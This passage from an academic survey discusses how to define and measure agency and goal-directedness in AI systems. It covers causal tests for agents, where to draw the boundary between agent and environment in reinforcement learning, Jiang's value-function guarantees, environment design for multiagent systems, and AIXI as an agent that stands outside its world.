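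McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, and that a system's behavior can be the *only* optimal behavior under some interpretation if and only if the system is deterministic. For any deterministic system, a theorist can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behavior makes success impossible. A payroll program, for example, can be interpreted as believing that it will fail forever unless it pays everyone exactly what it does. A system that acts randomly can't be uniquely optimal, because it mixes deterministic behaviors that would do just as well.

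Beliefs inferred in this way also depend on the goal. Suppose a system's first step achieves its goal nine times out of ten, but the system can't tell whether it did. If the step succeeded, action A would achieve the goal again, and if it failed, only action B would achieve it. An observer would bet that the first step succeeded, but the system should choose B, because it needs only one success and A works only if it has already had one. The system therefore acts as if it believed the first step had failed.

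McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' approach, because it means that no special kind of behavior identifies agents. Orseau and colleagues can partly answer this, since they compare how well the two descriptions predict behavior and can give contrived goals a low prior probability. But whether a system counts as an agent then depends heavily on the choice of prior. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources.

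### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses Dennett's idea to define a score. In its example, a mouse knows whether some cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. The score is how much better one can predict the mouse's choices by assuming that it wants the cheese than by tossing a coin. The assumption allows for any level of competence, and 0.8 fits best here. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the coin, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both score 0.69, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident.

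By this measure, a working thermostat would seem to score as high as a system with two options can, since the goal of keeping the room near the chosen temperature predicts everything it does. The score depends on which variables can be used to define the goal. If they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, much as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals defined over chosen variables, such as states of the world. They add that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative.

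In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that random and optimal behavior are sometimes indistinguishable. Their cases include a maze with no cheese, a stone that "craves" cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These cases weaken the measure only slightly, because it gives a score of zero when nothing a system does can affect the goal, and zero means only that there is no evidence.

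Rajcic and Søgaard's better objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or later. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. They calculated optimal policies for a small grid and enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by chance. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those were its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. But further experiments can often narrow down the goal, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece and seeing whether the mouse still comes.

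Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to measure goal-directedness in trained language models. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on math problems, giving some copies a training signal from every token of the text and others a signal from only one or ten tokens. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. However, this measures goal-directedness only if a sparser training signal makes a model more goal-directed, which they assumed.

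Poor results may come from a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the degree to which a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and each measurement was unreliable, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it were equally careful in the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 centimeters and careful work would give 16.8, a model whose towers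 averaged 15.9 would score 0.5. Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped somewhat.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered another explanation for failure, that an agent may pursue its goal using a mistaken map. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square and trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. It is unclear whether the map guides the model's moves,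 because simple edits to the relevant internal activity didn't reliably change them.

A goal that fits a system's observed behavior well may still predict its behavior poorly in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on what an observer can predict about it in unfamiliar environments from its behavior alone. An observer can learn more by deliberately changing the environment and seeing how the system responds.

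### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximize its profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

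Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. This objection seems a little unfair, since "stays where it is" is a very short device description. Their stronger objection is that the method has little evidence to use if a system makes only a single two-way choice.

Their opening example involves such a choice. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how the best choice changes with the two probabilities.

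| *p* (goes where it meant to) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X*, and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Kenton and colleagues pair each with a second variable, its mechanism, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of *X* is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*, the mechanism of *U* is the cheese's usual location, *q*, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's decision rule. In most causal models, changing one mechanism does not change the others. If changing *p* or *q* changes the decision rule, this suggests that there is an agent.

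The procedure for finding agents has five steps:

1. Choose the variables, and make sure that one can measure and change both the variables and their mechanisms.
2. Take each pair of variables in turn, including mechanisms. Hold everything else fixed, vary one member of the pair, and draw an arrow to the other if it changes. For the mouse, this gives arrows from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*, and arrows from the mechanisms of *X* and *U* to the decision rule.
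3. Find out what the system cares about for its own sake, by disconnecting each variable from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing in the model depends on *U*, so the mouse continues to adapt to the cheese's location.
4. Check that the system adapts because of what its choice brings about. If the choice no longer affects the mouse's position, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location, and it should stop.
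5. Call an arrow between mechanisms "terminal" if it passes both checks. The variable whose mechanism the arrow leads to is a decision, and the one whose mechanism it comes from is a goal. Terminal arrows that connect to one another belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, *D* comes out as a decision, *U* as its goal and *X* as neither.

The mouse must be able to find out about each change. An experimenter could run many trials with the new probabilities and wait for the mouse's habits to settle. Secretly moving the cheese in a single trial would not work as a test.

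Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right agents under certain assumptions, including that every agent always chooses optimally and that the experimenter can change every mechanism freely. Real systems will rarely meet these assumptions fully. For example, the procedure would miss an animal that learns too slowly to respond to the changes. It also wrongly merges two agents into one when they share a goal, as when a robot assists a person.

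An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't one. A can-collecting robot with a fixed rule would keep visiting its charger after it stopped working, while a robot that was still learning would eventually stop. A bacterium with a fixed chemical circuit presumably resembles the thermostat, with evolution in place of the designers.

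Including the creation process makes it easy to find agents. If a plumber chose a rock to fit a pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass the test, although the plumber does all the adapting. Kenton and colleagues see it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right, but it means that whether the thermostat is an agent depends on how much of its history one includes.

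*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to test whether a system merely appears to have goals or has mechanisms that store and stabilize information about them.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame". They split the third of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions in two, which gives four properties of an agent: it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue that goal. A reference frame is a set of choices that determines whether a system has each property.

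They say that nearly every agent has several plausible *boundaries*. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Nan Jiang makes a similar point about the parts of a learning program.

Kenton and colleagues say that whether their procedure counts a system as the *source of its actions* depends on which causal variables one chooses. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal, and the mouse seems to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. They also analyze a learning program with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts rewards. The procedure finds two agents when the variables are detailed and one when they are coarser.

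The zero reward function shows why a goal has to be identified relative to a frame. Some principle must exclude trivial goals, such as a rock's goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. That principle could be a preference for simple goals, or Dennett's test of whether the goal helps to explain the behavior.

Whether a system *adapts* depends on whether a change in behavior means a change in its output or in the rule it follows. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it always follows the same rule, so it adapts only in the first sense.

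Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Velocity is also relative to a frame. A passenger sitting on a train may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometers an hour relative to the ground. Both figures are matters of fact, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Agency resembles velocity in the first respect, since whether the mouse adapts is also a matter of fact once someone has chosen the variables and the changes to make.

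The comparison is weaker in the second respect. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they neither formally define a frame nor prove that agency depends on one. They also have no rule for converting a judgment made in one frame into a judgment in another. Some of their supporting claims are narrower than their conclusion. They say that in some cases the choice of variables decides whether an agent is present, but it doesn't follow that every judgment about agency depends on such a choice.

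Frames for agency also differ from frames for velocity because some are clearly better than others. Physics gives no reason to prefer the train to the ground, but a frame that accepts the zero reward as a goal is useless because it can't distinguish any system from any other. The best frame can also depend on the purpose of the inquiry. An engineer who wants to know what will happen when the heater is replaced should include the heater among the variables and leave out the thermostat's designers, since they won't be involved. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide.

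Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that some systems determine part of the frame themselves. An observer can draw a boundary around half a bacterium, but the processes inside it would not keep one another going. The zero reward function fits everything the bacterium does, but an observer who assigns it that function doesn't change what would kill it. On this view, observers discover the boundary and the norm, and can be wrong about them.

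This is a good but incomplete reply to the claims about boundaries and goals. Somebody still has to decide how strongly two processes must depend on each other, and over what period, to belong to the same system. Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that whether a system modulates its coupling with the environment depends on how one models it, so the source of action remains relative to the model even for a cell. And the reply applies only to systems that maintain themselves. A thermostat has no boundary or norm of its own to discover, so anyone asking whether it is an agent has to supply both.

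## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Engineers draw the boundary between a machine agent and its environment in different places, and two standard textbooks disagree about which side a robot's body is on. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto say that a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors should usually count as parts of the environment, as should the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or animal. In *Agents and Environments*, Poole and Mackworth say that an agent consists of a body and a controller.

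One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot arm that repeatedly picks up objects and puts them down somewhere else. To move the arm quickly and smoothly, the learning program has to control the motors directly. Its actions might be motor voltages, and its states might be the latest joint angles and velocities. The reward might be +1 for each object moved, with a small penalty for jerky motion.

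Poole and Mackworth would call the voltages "commands", which the controller sends to the body, and the joint readings "percepts", which the body sends to the controller. They reserve "action" for what the body does in the world, such as moving the links of an arm, and "stimuli" for what reaches the body from outside.

| | Sutton and Barto | Poole and Mackworth |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The learning program | The program and the arm |
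| What comes in | Joint angles and velocities | Light, bumps and other stimuli |
| What goes out | Motor voltages | Movements of the arm |
| If a joint wears out | The environment has changed | The agent has changed |

Much of this disagreement is about words. Poole and Mackworth's controller does the same job as Sutton and Barto's agent, and Poole and Mackworth note that the controller treats the body and the environment together. A programmer could follow either book and write the same code for the arm, but the two accounts classify some events differently. Poole and Mackworth let the body act without going through the controller, as in human reflexes or a robot's emergency stop. If somebody presses the arm's stop button, they would count the stop as the agent's action, while Sutton and Barto would count it as an event in the agent's environment.

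### The control rule

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including its body and the can-collecting robot's battery. A program controlling a robot arm can choose any voltage, but it can't choose where the arm will be a moment later, because that also depends on the arm's momentum and load. Knowing how something works doesn't make it part of the agent. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube and be unable to solve it. The same rule places rewards outside the agent, even though an animal's body presumably computes its own, because an agent that could set its reward to any number would no longer have a task.

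Sutton and Barto include an exercise that gives four possible answers to what a driver's actions are. Each answer puts the boundary between agent and environment in a different place.

| Actions | Where the line falls | What the environment then includes |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle twitches | Between brain and body | Limbs, car and road |
| Using the accelerator, brake and steering wheel | Between body and car | Car and road |
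| Tire torques | Between tires and road | Road |
| Choosing where to drive | Around the choice of destination | Everything that gets the car there, including the driver's skill |

The exercise asks whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

Muscle twitches seem to fit the control rule best. A driver can't produce whatever tire torque they want, especially on ice, and the brake pedal moves only if the leg does. But a tired muscle doesn't always twitch on command either, so one could move the boundary further in, to the signal the brain sends to the muscle. The choice of destination raises the same issue, because a driver can decide at will to go to the airport but can't arrive there at will. If the action is the choice rather than its result, every row of the table can satisfy the rule.

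The rule therefore can't determine the boundary by itself. It works better for sorting everything else once somebody has chosen the actions. Sutton and Barto come close to saying this when they write that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice people fix it when they select particular states, actions and rewards. A complicated robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and one agent's high-level decision may be part of the state to which a lower-level agent responds. For instance, the can-collecting robot's decision to search could be an input to another program that learns to steer.

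The rule is harder to apply to the inside of the agent. A Q-learning program might store what it has learned as weights, which are numbers that determine how much reward it expects from each action. After each step, it adjusts the weights slightly, in a way that depends on the reward it just received. It can't set them arbitrarily, so the rule, read literally, places them in the environment. Sutton and Barto can't intend this, since they define the agent as the thing that learns.

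Many programs calculate the value of an action by multiplying each feature of the situation by a weight and adding up the results. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) places the features outside the agent, because they are how the environment appears, and the weights inside, because they are what the agent values. Drawing the line by what the numbers are for fits ordinary usage better than drawing it by who can change them. It still doesn't give a unique line, as Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge, because a "feature" can be anything from a raw observation to the agent's whole summary of its situation.

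Memory is harder to place because some agents can rewrite it. In *Memory as Action*, Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to manage their own working memory, the text of their earlier steps. A model can delete any of these records and write a note in their place. By the control rule, this memory should be inside the agent, although the model can't restore what it has deleted. But the paper describes the problem as an MDP in which the working memory is the state and editing it is an action, like searching the web. This puts the memory in the environment, along with a robot's battery charge.

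Memory can also be physically outside the agent. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give the example of a reader who folds down the corner of a page instead of remembering its number. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from it without making the next observation harder to predict.

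Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which simulated agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 weights for each action that could see the shortest path marked on the grid earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights that saw no path. The experimenters had drawn this path, so it was more of a signpost than a memory. But they also report evidence of the effect when the path formed as the agent explored.

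Folding the corner of a page and remembering its number both let a reader find their place again, so a memory's function doesn't tell us whether it belongs to the agent or the environment. Using control to draw the boundary gives a strange result. A reader can unfold the corner at will but can't choose to forget the number, so applying the rule strictly would give us more reason to count the corner as part of the reader than the number.

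### One learner, two guarantees

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, asked how reinforcement learning theory is affected when the boundary between agent and environment moves and nothing else changes. Programs that learn to play Atari games often shrink the screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as the environment's last step or the agent's first. The program runs the same way in both cases, but the state is a small image in the first and a large one in the second. Many algorithms are designed to learn the optimal value function, which gives the most reward the agent can expect after each action in each state. If the states are different, so is the function, and it is unclear which one the algorithm is supposed to learn.

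In Jiang's main example, a learner meets one of two contexts, A or B, with equal probability. It has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and then the episode ends. The learner has a set of candidate functions that predict the reward. It picks the candidate with the smallest average squared error on its data, then takes the action that candidate rates highest. Here the only candidate predicts 0.5 in both contexts, so the learner picks it, takes the only action and gets an average reward of 0.5.

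There are two ways to describe this. Either A and B are distinct states that the agent's predictor can't tell apart, or the environment has already merged them into one state with a random reward of 1 or 0.

The standard theorem assumes that one of the candidates is the true reward function. A more forgiving version allows for error and guarantees that the learner will earn at least

*v*ₘₐₓ − 2√(*C*(*ε* + *δ*))

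Here *v*ₘₐₓ is the most any policy could earn on average, which is 0.5. *C* depends on how often the data include each action, and is 1 when there is only one action. *ε* is the extra squared error from failing to pick the best candidate, which is 0 because there is only one candidate. *δ* is the average squared difference between the best candidate and the true expected reward.

If A and B are distinct, the true expected rewards are 1 and 0, so

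*δ* = ½(0.5 − 1)² + ½(0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

and the theorem guarantees 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If A and B are merged, the true expected reward is 0.5, exactly as the candidate predicts. Then *δ* is 0 and the theorem guarantees 0.5.

A guarantee of −0.5 is uninformative, because no reward is ever below 0. Yet whether A and B are distinct or merged, the learner receives the same rewards, makes the same predictions, earns the same 0.5 and has the same average squared error of 0.25. This error counts against the candidate function if A and B are distinct, and as unpredictable noise if they are merged.

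More data wouldn't necessarily show which description is right. Jiang proves that, for any amount of ordinary data, there are problems in which no method can determine whether the candidates include the true function much more reliably than by guessing. If there are so many contexts that the learner is unlikely to see the same one twice, it can't tell whether the context or a coin toss determines the reward.

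### What depends on the line, and the repair

The values of states and actions depend on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. So do the best policy, the most reward that any policy could obtain, and the Bellman error, which measures how far a value function is from being consistent with its own estimates one step later. But the average reward that a given policy obtains from the usual starting conditions does not depend on the line. Neither does the behavior of many algorithms, including the learner in the example, provided that the set of candidate functions stays the same.

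The best policy can depend on how the environment is described. Suppose a player chooses between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, then guesses how the chosen coin will land. In a computer simulation, a random number generator determines the result. If the state includes the generator's internal settings, the best policy is to calculate the result and guess it, which wins every time with either coin. If it doesn't, the best policy is to choose the biased coin and guess heads, which wins 90% of the time.

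Jiang repairs the guarantee by restating its assumptions so that they refer to states and actions only through the candidates' predictions, averaged over data that the learner could naturally collect. The prediction for a particular data point is the same number wherever the line falls. The new theorem doesn't need a candidate that is right in every state, only a "valid" one that meets two conditions:

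- Its average prediction equals the average reward, whichever candidate is used to choose the actions.
- Every other candidate has a larger squared error, by exactly the average squared difference between that candidate's predictions and those of the valid one.

The condition on squared error ensures that the learner can find a valid candidate. Suppose both contexts pay 0.5, one candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another predicts 0.6 in both. The first has the right average, but its squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second. The learner would therefore pick the second, whose average is wrong.

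In the original example, the function that always predicts 0.5 is valid, because the average reward is 0.5 and there are no other candidates. The new theorem guarantees at least *u* − 2√(*Cε*), where *u* is the average reward from acting on a valid candidate. In the example, this bound is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 whether the contexts are distinct or merged.

The new guarantee compares the learner with the reward it could get by using a valid candidate, rather than with the best possible policy. This concession seems reasonable, since the best possible policy depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. Jiang also extends the analysis to problems with many steps, but leaves open what to do when no candidate is valid. Jiang does not want theorists to abandon the older analysis, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

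### Boundaries that move

In Jiang's example, only the description changes. Other researchers think the boundary can move as an agent acts or learns. One example is Bohr's stick, which Anna Harutyunyan also discussed in a 2020 note that Abel and colleagues cite. When someone crossing a dark room uses a stick to feel for the furniture, it works much like a longer arm. If they stop to check the stick for cracks, it is another object in the room.

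Harutyunyan and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries, while Inga remembers them. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Harutyunyan and colleagues sketch a mathematical version in which features and weights are complex numbers. They say that when the two match perfectly, the environment becomes "essentially part of the agent" and the boundary disappears. But the mathematics shows at most that features and weights can match, and two things can match without one being part of the other.

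Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. The robot arm illustrates how this might work. At first, its program can choose voltages but can only observe where the gripper ends up. Once it has learned which voltages take the gripper to each point, it can treat moving the gripper to a point as an action, and plan with positions instead of voltages. Gupta uses shifting boundaries to define what it means to build knowledge, and to connect reinforcement learning with planning.

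The proposal fits the control rule, because learning brings more of the world under the agent's control. But this control is never complete. A heavy object or a worn joint may make the gripper miss, and then the program has to observe the gripper's position again. Anyone who uses a moving boundary needs to say how reliable control must be for something to count as part of the agent, and a more lenient standard will make the agent larger.

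### Better and worse places for the line

Jiang's example shows that important theoretical quantities depend on where the line is drawn, but it doesn't show that every line is equally good, because it keeps the machinery the same throughout. In practice, an engineer who moves the line usually changes the machinery too. For example, a program that outputs joint velocities needs other software to convert them into torques, the turning forces at the joints, while a program that outputs torques has to learn that job itself.

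In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) compared four sets of actions for a real robot arm with seven joints. The program could specify changes in the gripper's position and orientation, the velocity of those changes, changes in the joint angles, or joint velocities. With each set, they trained the program in simulation to pick up or push a red block, using images from a camera on the arm's wrist, and then transferred it to the real arm. The choice of actions significantly affected the results, and joint velocities gave the smoothest movement and the best performance on both tasks.

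The best choice can also depend on the task. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) reports that a program controlling torques learned fastest when the arm only had to reach for a target, but did not reliably learn a pushing task from the same amount of data. Azimi and colleagues cite research on two-legged robots in which controlling torques worked better on the real machine than controlling joint positions, but took more data to learn.

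The line between agent and environment can matter even if the program's actions stay the same. Some planning programs try out many possible futures before each move, restoring the current state each time. If they do this by copying the computer's memory, they also restore the random number generator, so the same moves always lead to the same result. In the coin game, such a program could find out how the coin will land before guessing, and would win every time whichever coin it chose. A second program that imitated it without access to the generator would learn nothing about which coin to choose. Jiang proves with a more abstract example that demonstrations from a policy optimal for one boundary can be useless to a learner restricted to another.

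These are reasons to prefer one boundary for a particular job. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to draw its own boundary, and these reasons don't show that the arm has done so. Sutton and Barto say that choosing states and actions is at present "more art than science." The sensible answer to their driving exercise depends on the learner. Someone who can already control their arms and legs but has never driven needs to learn what the pedals and steering wheel do. A courier who has driven for years and wants to finish the day's deliveries sooner needs to learn where to go next.

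## What a definition has to say about the environment

Most of the software researchers' definitions describe the agent without specifying its environment. Reinforcement learning usually specifies the environment as an MDP, but almost anything that chooses actions can be the agent.

Wooldridge deliberately leaves the type of environment open, because agents can occupy many types. He makes one general point, that an agent has at best partial control over its environment. For example, a thermostat can switch on the heating, but the room may stay cold if the door is open.

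### Five ways in which environments differ

Wooldridge then repeats a classification by Russell and Norvig, who ask five questions about an environment.

| Question | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agent's sensors give it the complete state? (accessible) | Chess | Poker |
| Do the current state and the agents' actions settle the next state? (deterministic) | Chess | Backgammon |
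| Does experience divide into episodes that don't affect one another? (episodic) | Picking parts off a conveyor belt | Chess |
| Does the environment stay the same while the agent decides? (static) | Chess without a clock | Taxi driving |
| Is there a limited number of distinct percepts and actions? (discrete) | Chess | Taxi driving |

Chess with a clock is "semidynamic", because the board does not change while the player thinks but the player's score falls as time passes. The hardest environments are inaccessible, non-episodic, dynamic and continuous, and driving a taxi has all four properties.

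How an environment is classified depends partly on the agent. Russell and Norvig call an environment accessible or dynamic *for* a particular agent. Poker, for example, is deterministic for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards in the deck, but not for anyone else.

Moving the boundary between agent and environment also changes how the environment is classified. For the can-collecting robot's learning program, the environment is little more than a battery that is high or low. It is accessible, discrete, and static, because nothing happens until the program makes its next choice. If the agent is the whole robot, its environment is an office, which is inaccessible because cans are out of sight, dynamic because people walk about, and continuous.

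Specifying the environment as a finite MDP assumes that it is accessible, discrete and static in Russell and Norvig's sense. Researchers often drop the assumption of accessibility by using a partially observable MDP, which adds the probability of each observation in each state. But the environment is still static, so the agent can take as long as it likes over each step.

### The environment as something to design

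When many software agents work together, engineers have to build much of the environment as well as the agents. *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems* (Weyns, Omicini and Odell, 2006) argues that they should treat the environment as a component with its own responsibilities. Engineers usually call everything that isn't an agent "the environment" and deal with it as problems arise. Unassigned jobs then fall to the agents, which often become more complicated than they need to be.

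They define the environment as what "provides the surrounding conditions for agents to exist" and mediates both the agents' interactions and their access to resources. They distinguish three levels of support. At the basic level, an agent recording an appointment has to write values into a database table itself. At the next level, the environment offers an agenda and translates the agent's request into database commands. At the highest level, the environment also regulates what agents do and helps them coordinate. For example, it might maintain digital "pheromones", markers that agents drop and that spread and evaporate like ants' scent trails.

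Their main example is a system of driverless vehicles that carry loads around a warehouse. The vehicles can do little to their physical surroundings except pick up and put down loads, so the engineers added a virtual environment for the agents that control them. Each load that needs transport emits a field that attracts idle vehicles, while each vehicle emits a field that repels the others, so they don't all go for the same load. An agent that meets congestion marks that stretch of the map with a pheromone, a warning that gradually evaporates. Before moving, an agent marks the area that its vehicle will sweep through. If the area overlaps with another vehicle's, the priorities of the loads and vehicles determine which vehicle goes first.

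Each vehicle carries a local copy of this virtual environment, so no single program contains it. Vehicles exchange information when they come near each other. Part of the agent's environment is therefore inside the vehicle that the agent controls.

The example shows that the approach can work, but not that it works better than putting the same functions into the agents. It also shows that engineers can design the environment instead of treating it as whatever is left after they describe the agents. They could have made each agent discard old traffic reports, but they built this function into the environment.

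Weyns and colleagues also review earlier definitions of the environment. Parunak, for example, defines it as a state, which includes the agents, and a process that changes that state. Russell and Norvig similarly define the environment for their simulations by a starting state and a rule for updating it, but they keep the agents on a separate list.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Franklin and Graesser agree with Parunak, since they require an agent to be part of its environment. But their notation represents only what the agent contributes to the environment's next state. It has no symbol for the agent's memory or decision rule, so they do not work out how the environment might affect either.

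AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement-learning agent, shows what happens when a theory leaves out this possibility. It chooses its action *a*ₖ at step *k* as follows, where *m* is the last step, and *o* and *r* are observations and rewards:

*a*ₖ = arg max(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] × *W*

*W* = Σ 2⁻ᴸ, summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

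The parentheses after "max" and Σ show what varies. Each program *q* is a possible environment, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it. *W* is the total weight of the programs that would produce a particular series of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. A program *L* bits long has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. The first line uses these weights to compare possible futures, assuming the agent will also make the best choice at every later step.

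Suppose that only one step remains and that two programs fit everything observed so far. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The second is 5 bits long and gives 0 for A and 5 for B. A's score is 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 and B's is 5 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156, so AIXI chooses B, even though the program in which A is better has four times the weight.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces parts of this formula to William of Ockham's preference for simple hypotheses and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. AIXI assumes only that its environment follows a computable probability distribution. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, its main drawback is that it is incomputable, meaning that no computer could carry out the formula exactly. But researchers have built approximations, and Hutter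 reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

Every environment that AIXI considers is a computer program, and AIXI isn't one, so none of these environments can contain AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls AIXI an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but this means only that the agent and the environment interact.

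Researchers call such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in an online reference work, says that a Cartesian agent cannot, for example, drop an anvil on its own head or eat a psychedelic mushroom that changes how it thinks. The environment can send AIXI any observations and rewards, but it can't change its formula. If an anvil falls, AIXI may predict darkness and no further reward, but it still expects to keep choosing actions.

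A separated agent can still act to avoid its own destruction. The can-collecting robot, for example, protects its battery if running flat would shut it down forever. Damage to the decision rule is harder to handle. Suppose that three cans lie beside a strong magnet, which would corrupt the robot's program so that it only waited from then on. With the earlier rewards and a discount of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Fetching the three cans is then worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, less than the 16.95 from staying away and working as usual. But a planner that treats its decision rule as fixed assumes that it will also work as usual after fetching the cans, so it values fetching them at 3 + 0.9 × 16.95 = 18.25 and goes to the magnet.

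An engineer who knew about the magnet could fix this by adding a state in which every command results in waiting. AIXI considers environments with such a state, so it too could avoid the magnet if it had evidence of the danger beforehand. The separated picture can represent the effects of damage, but only if someone foresees the damage or the agent learns about it without suffering it.

### Putting the agent inside

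Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call the separated agent immortal and bring it into its environment in two steps. They first place the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent proposes the program it will run next, but the environment determines which program actually runs. Such an agent can predict that its engineers will give it new sensors, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. A device outside the environment, with unlimited computing power, still runs the code.

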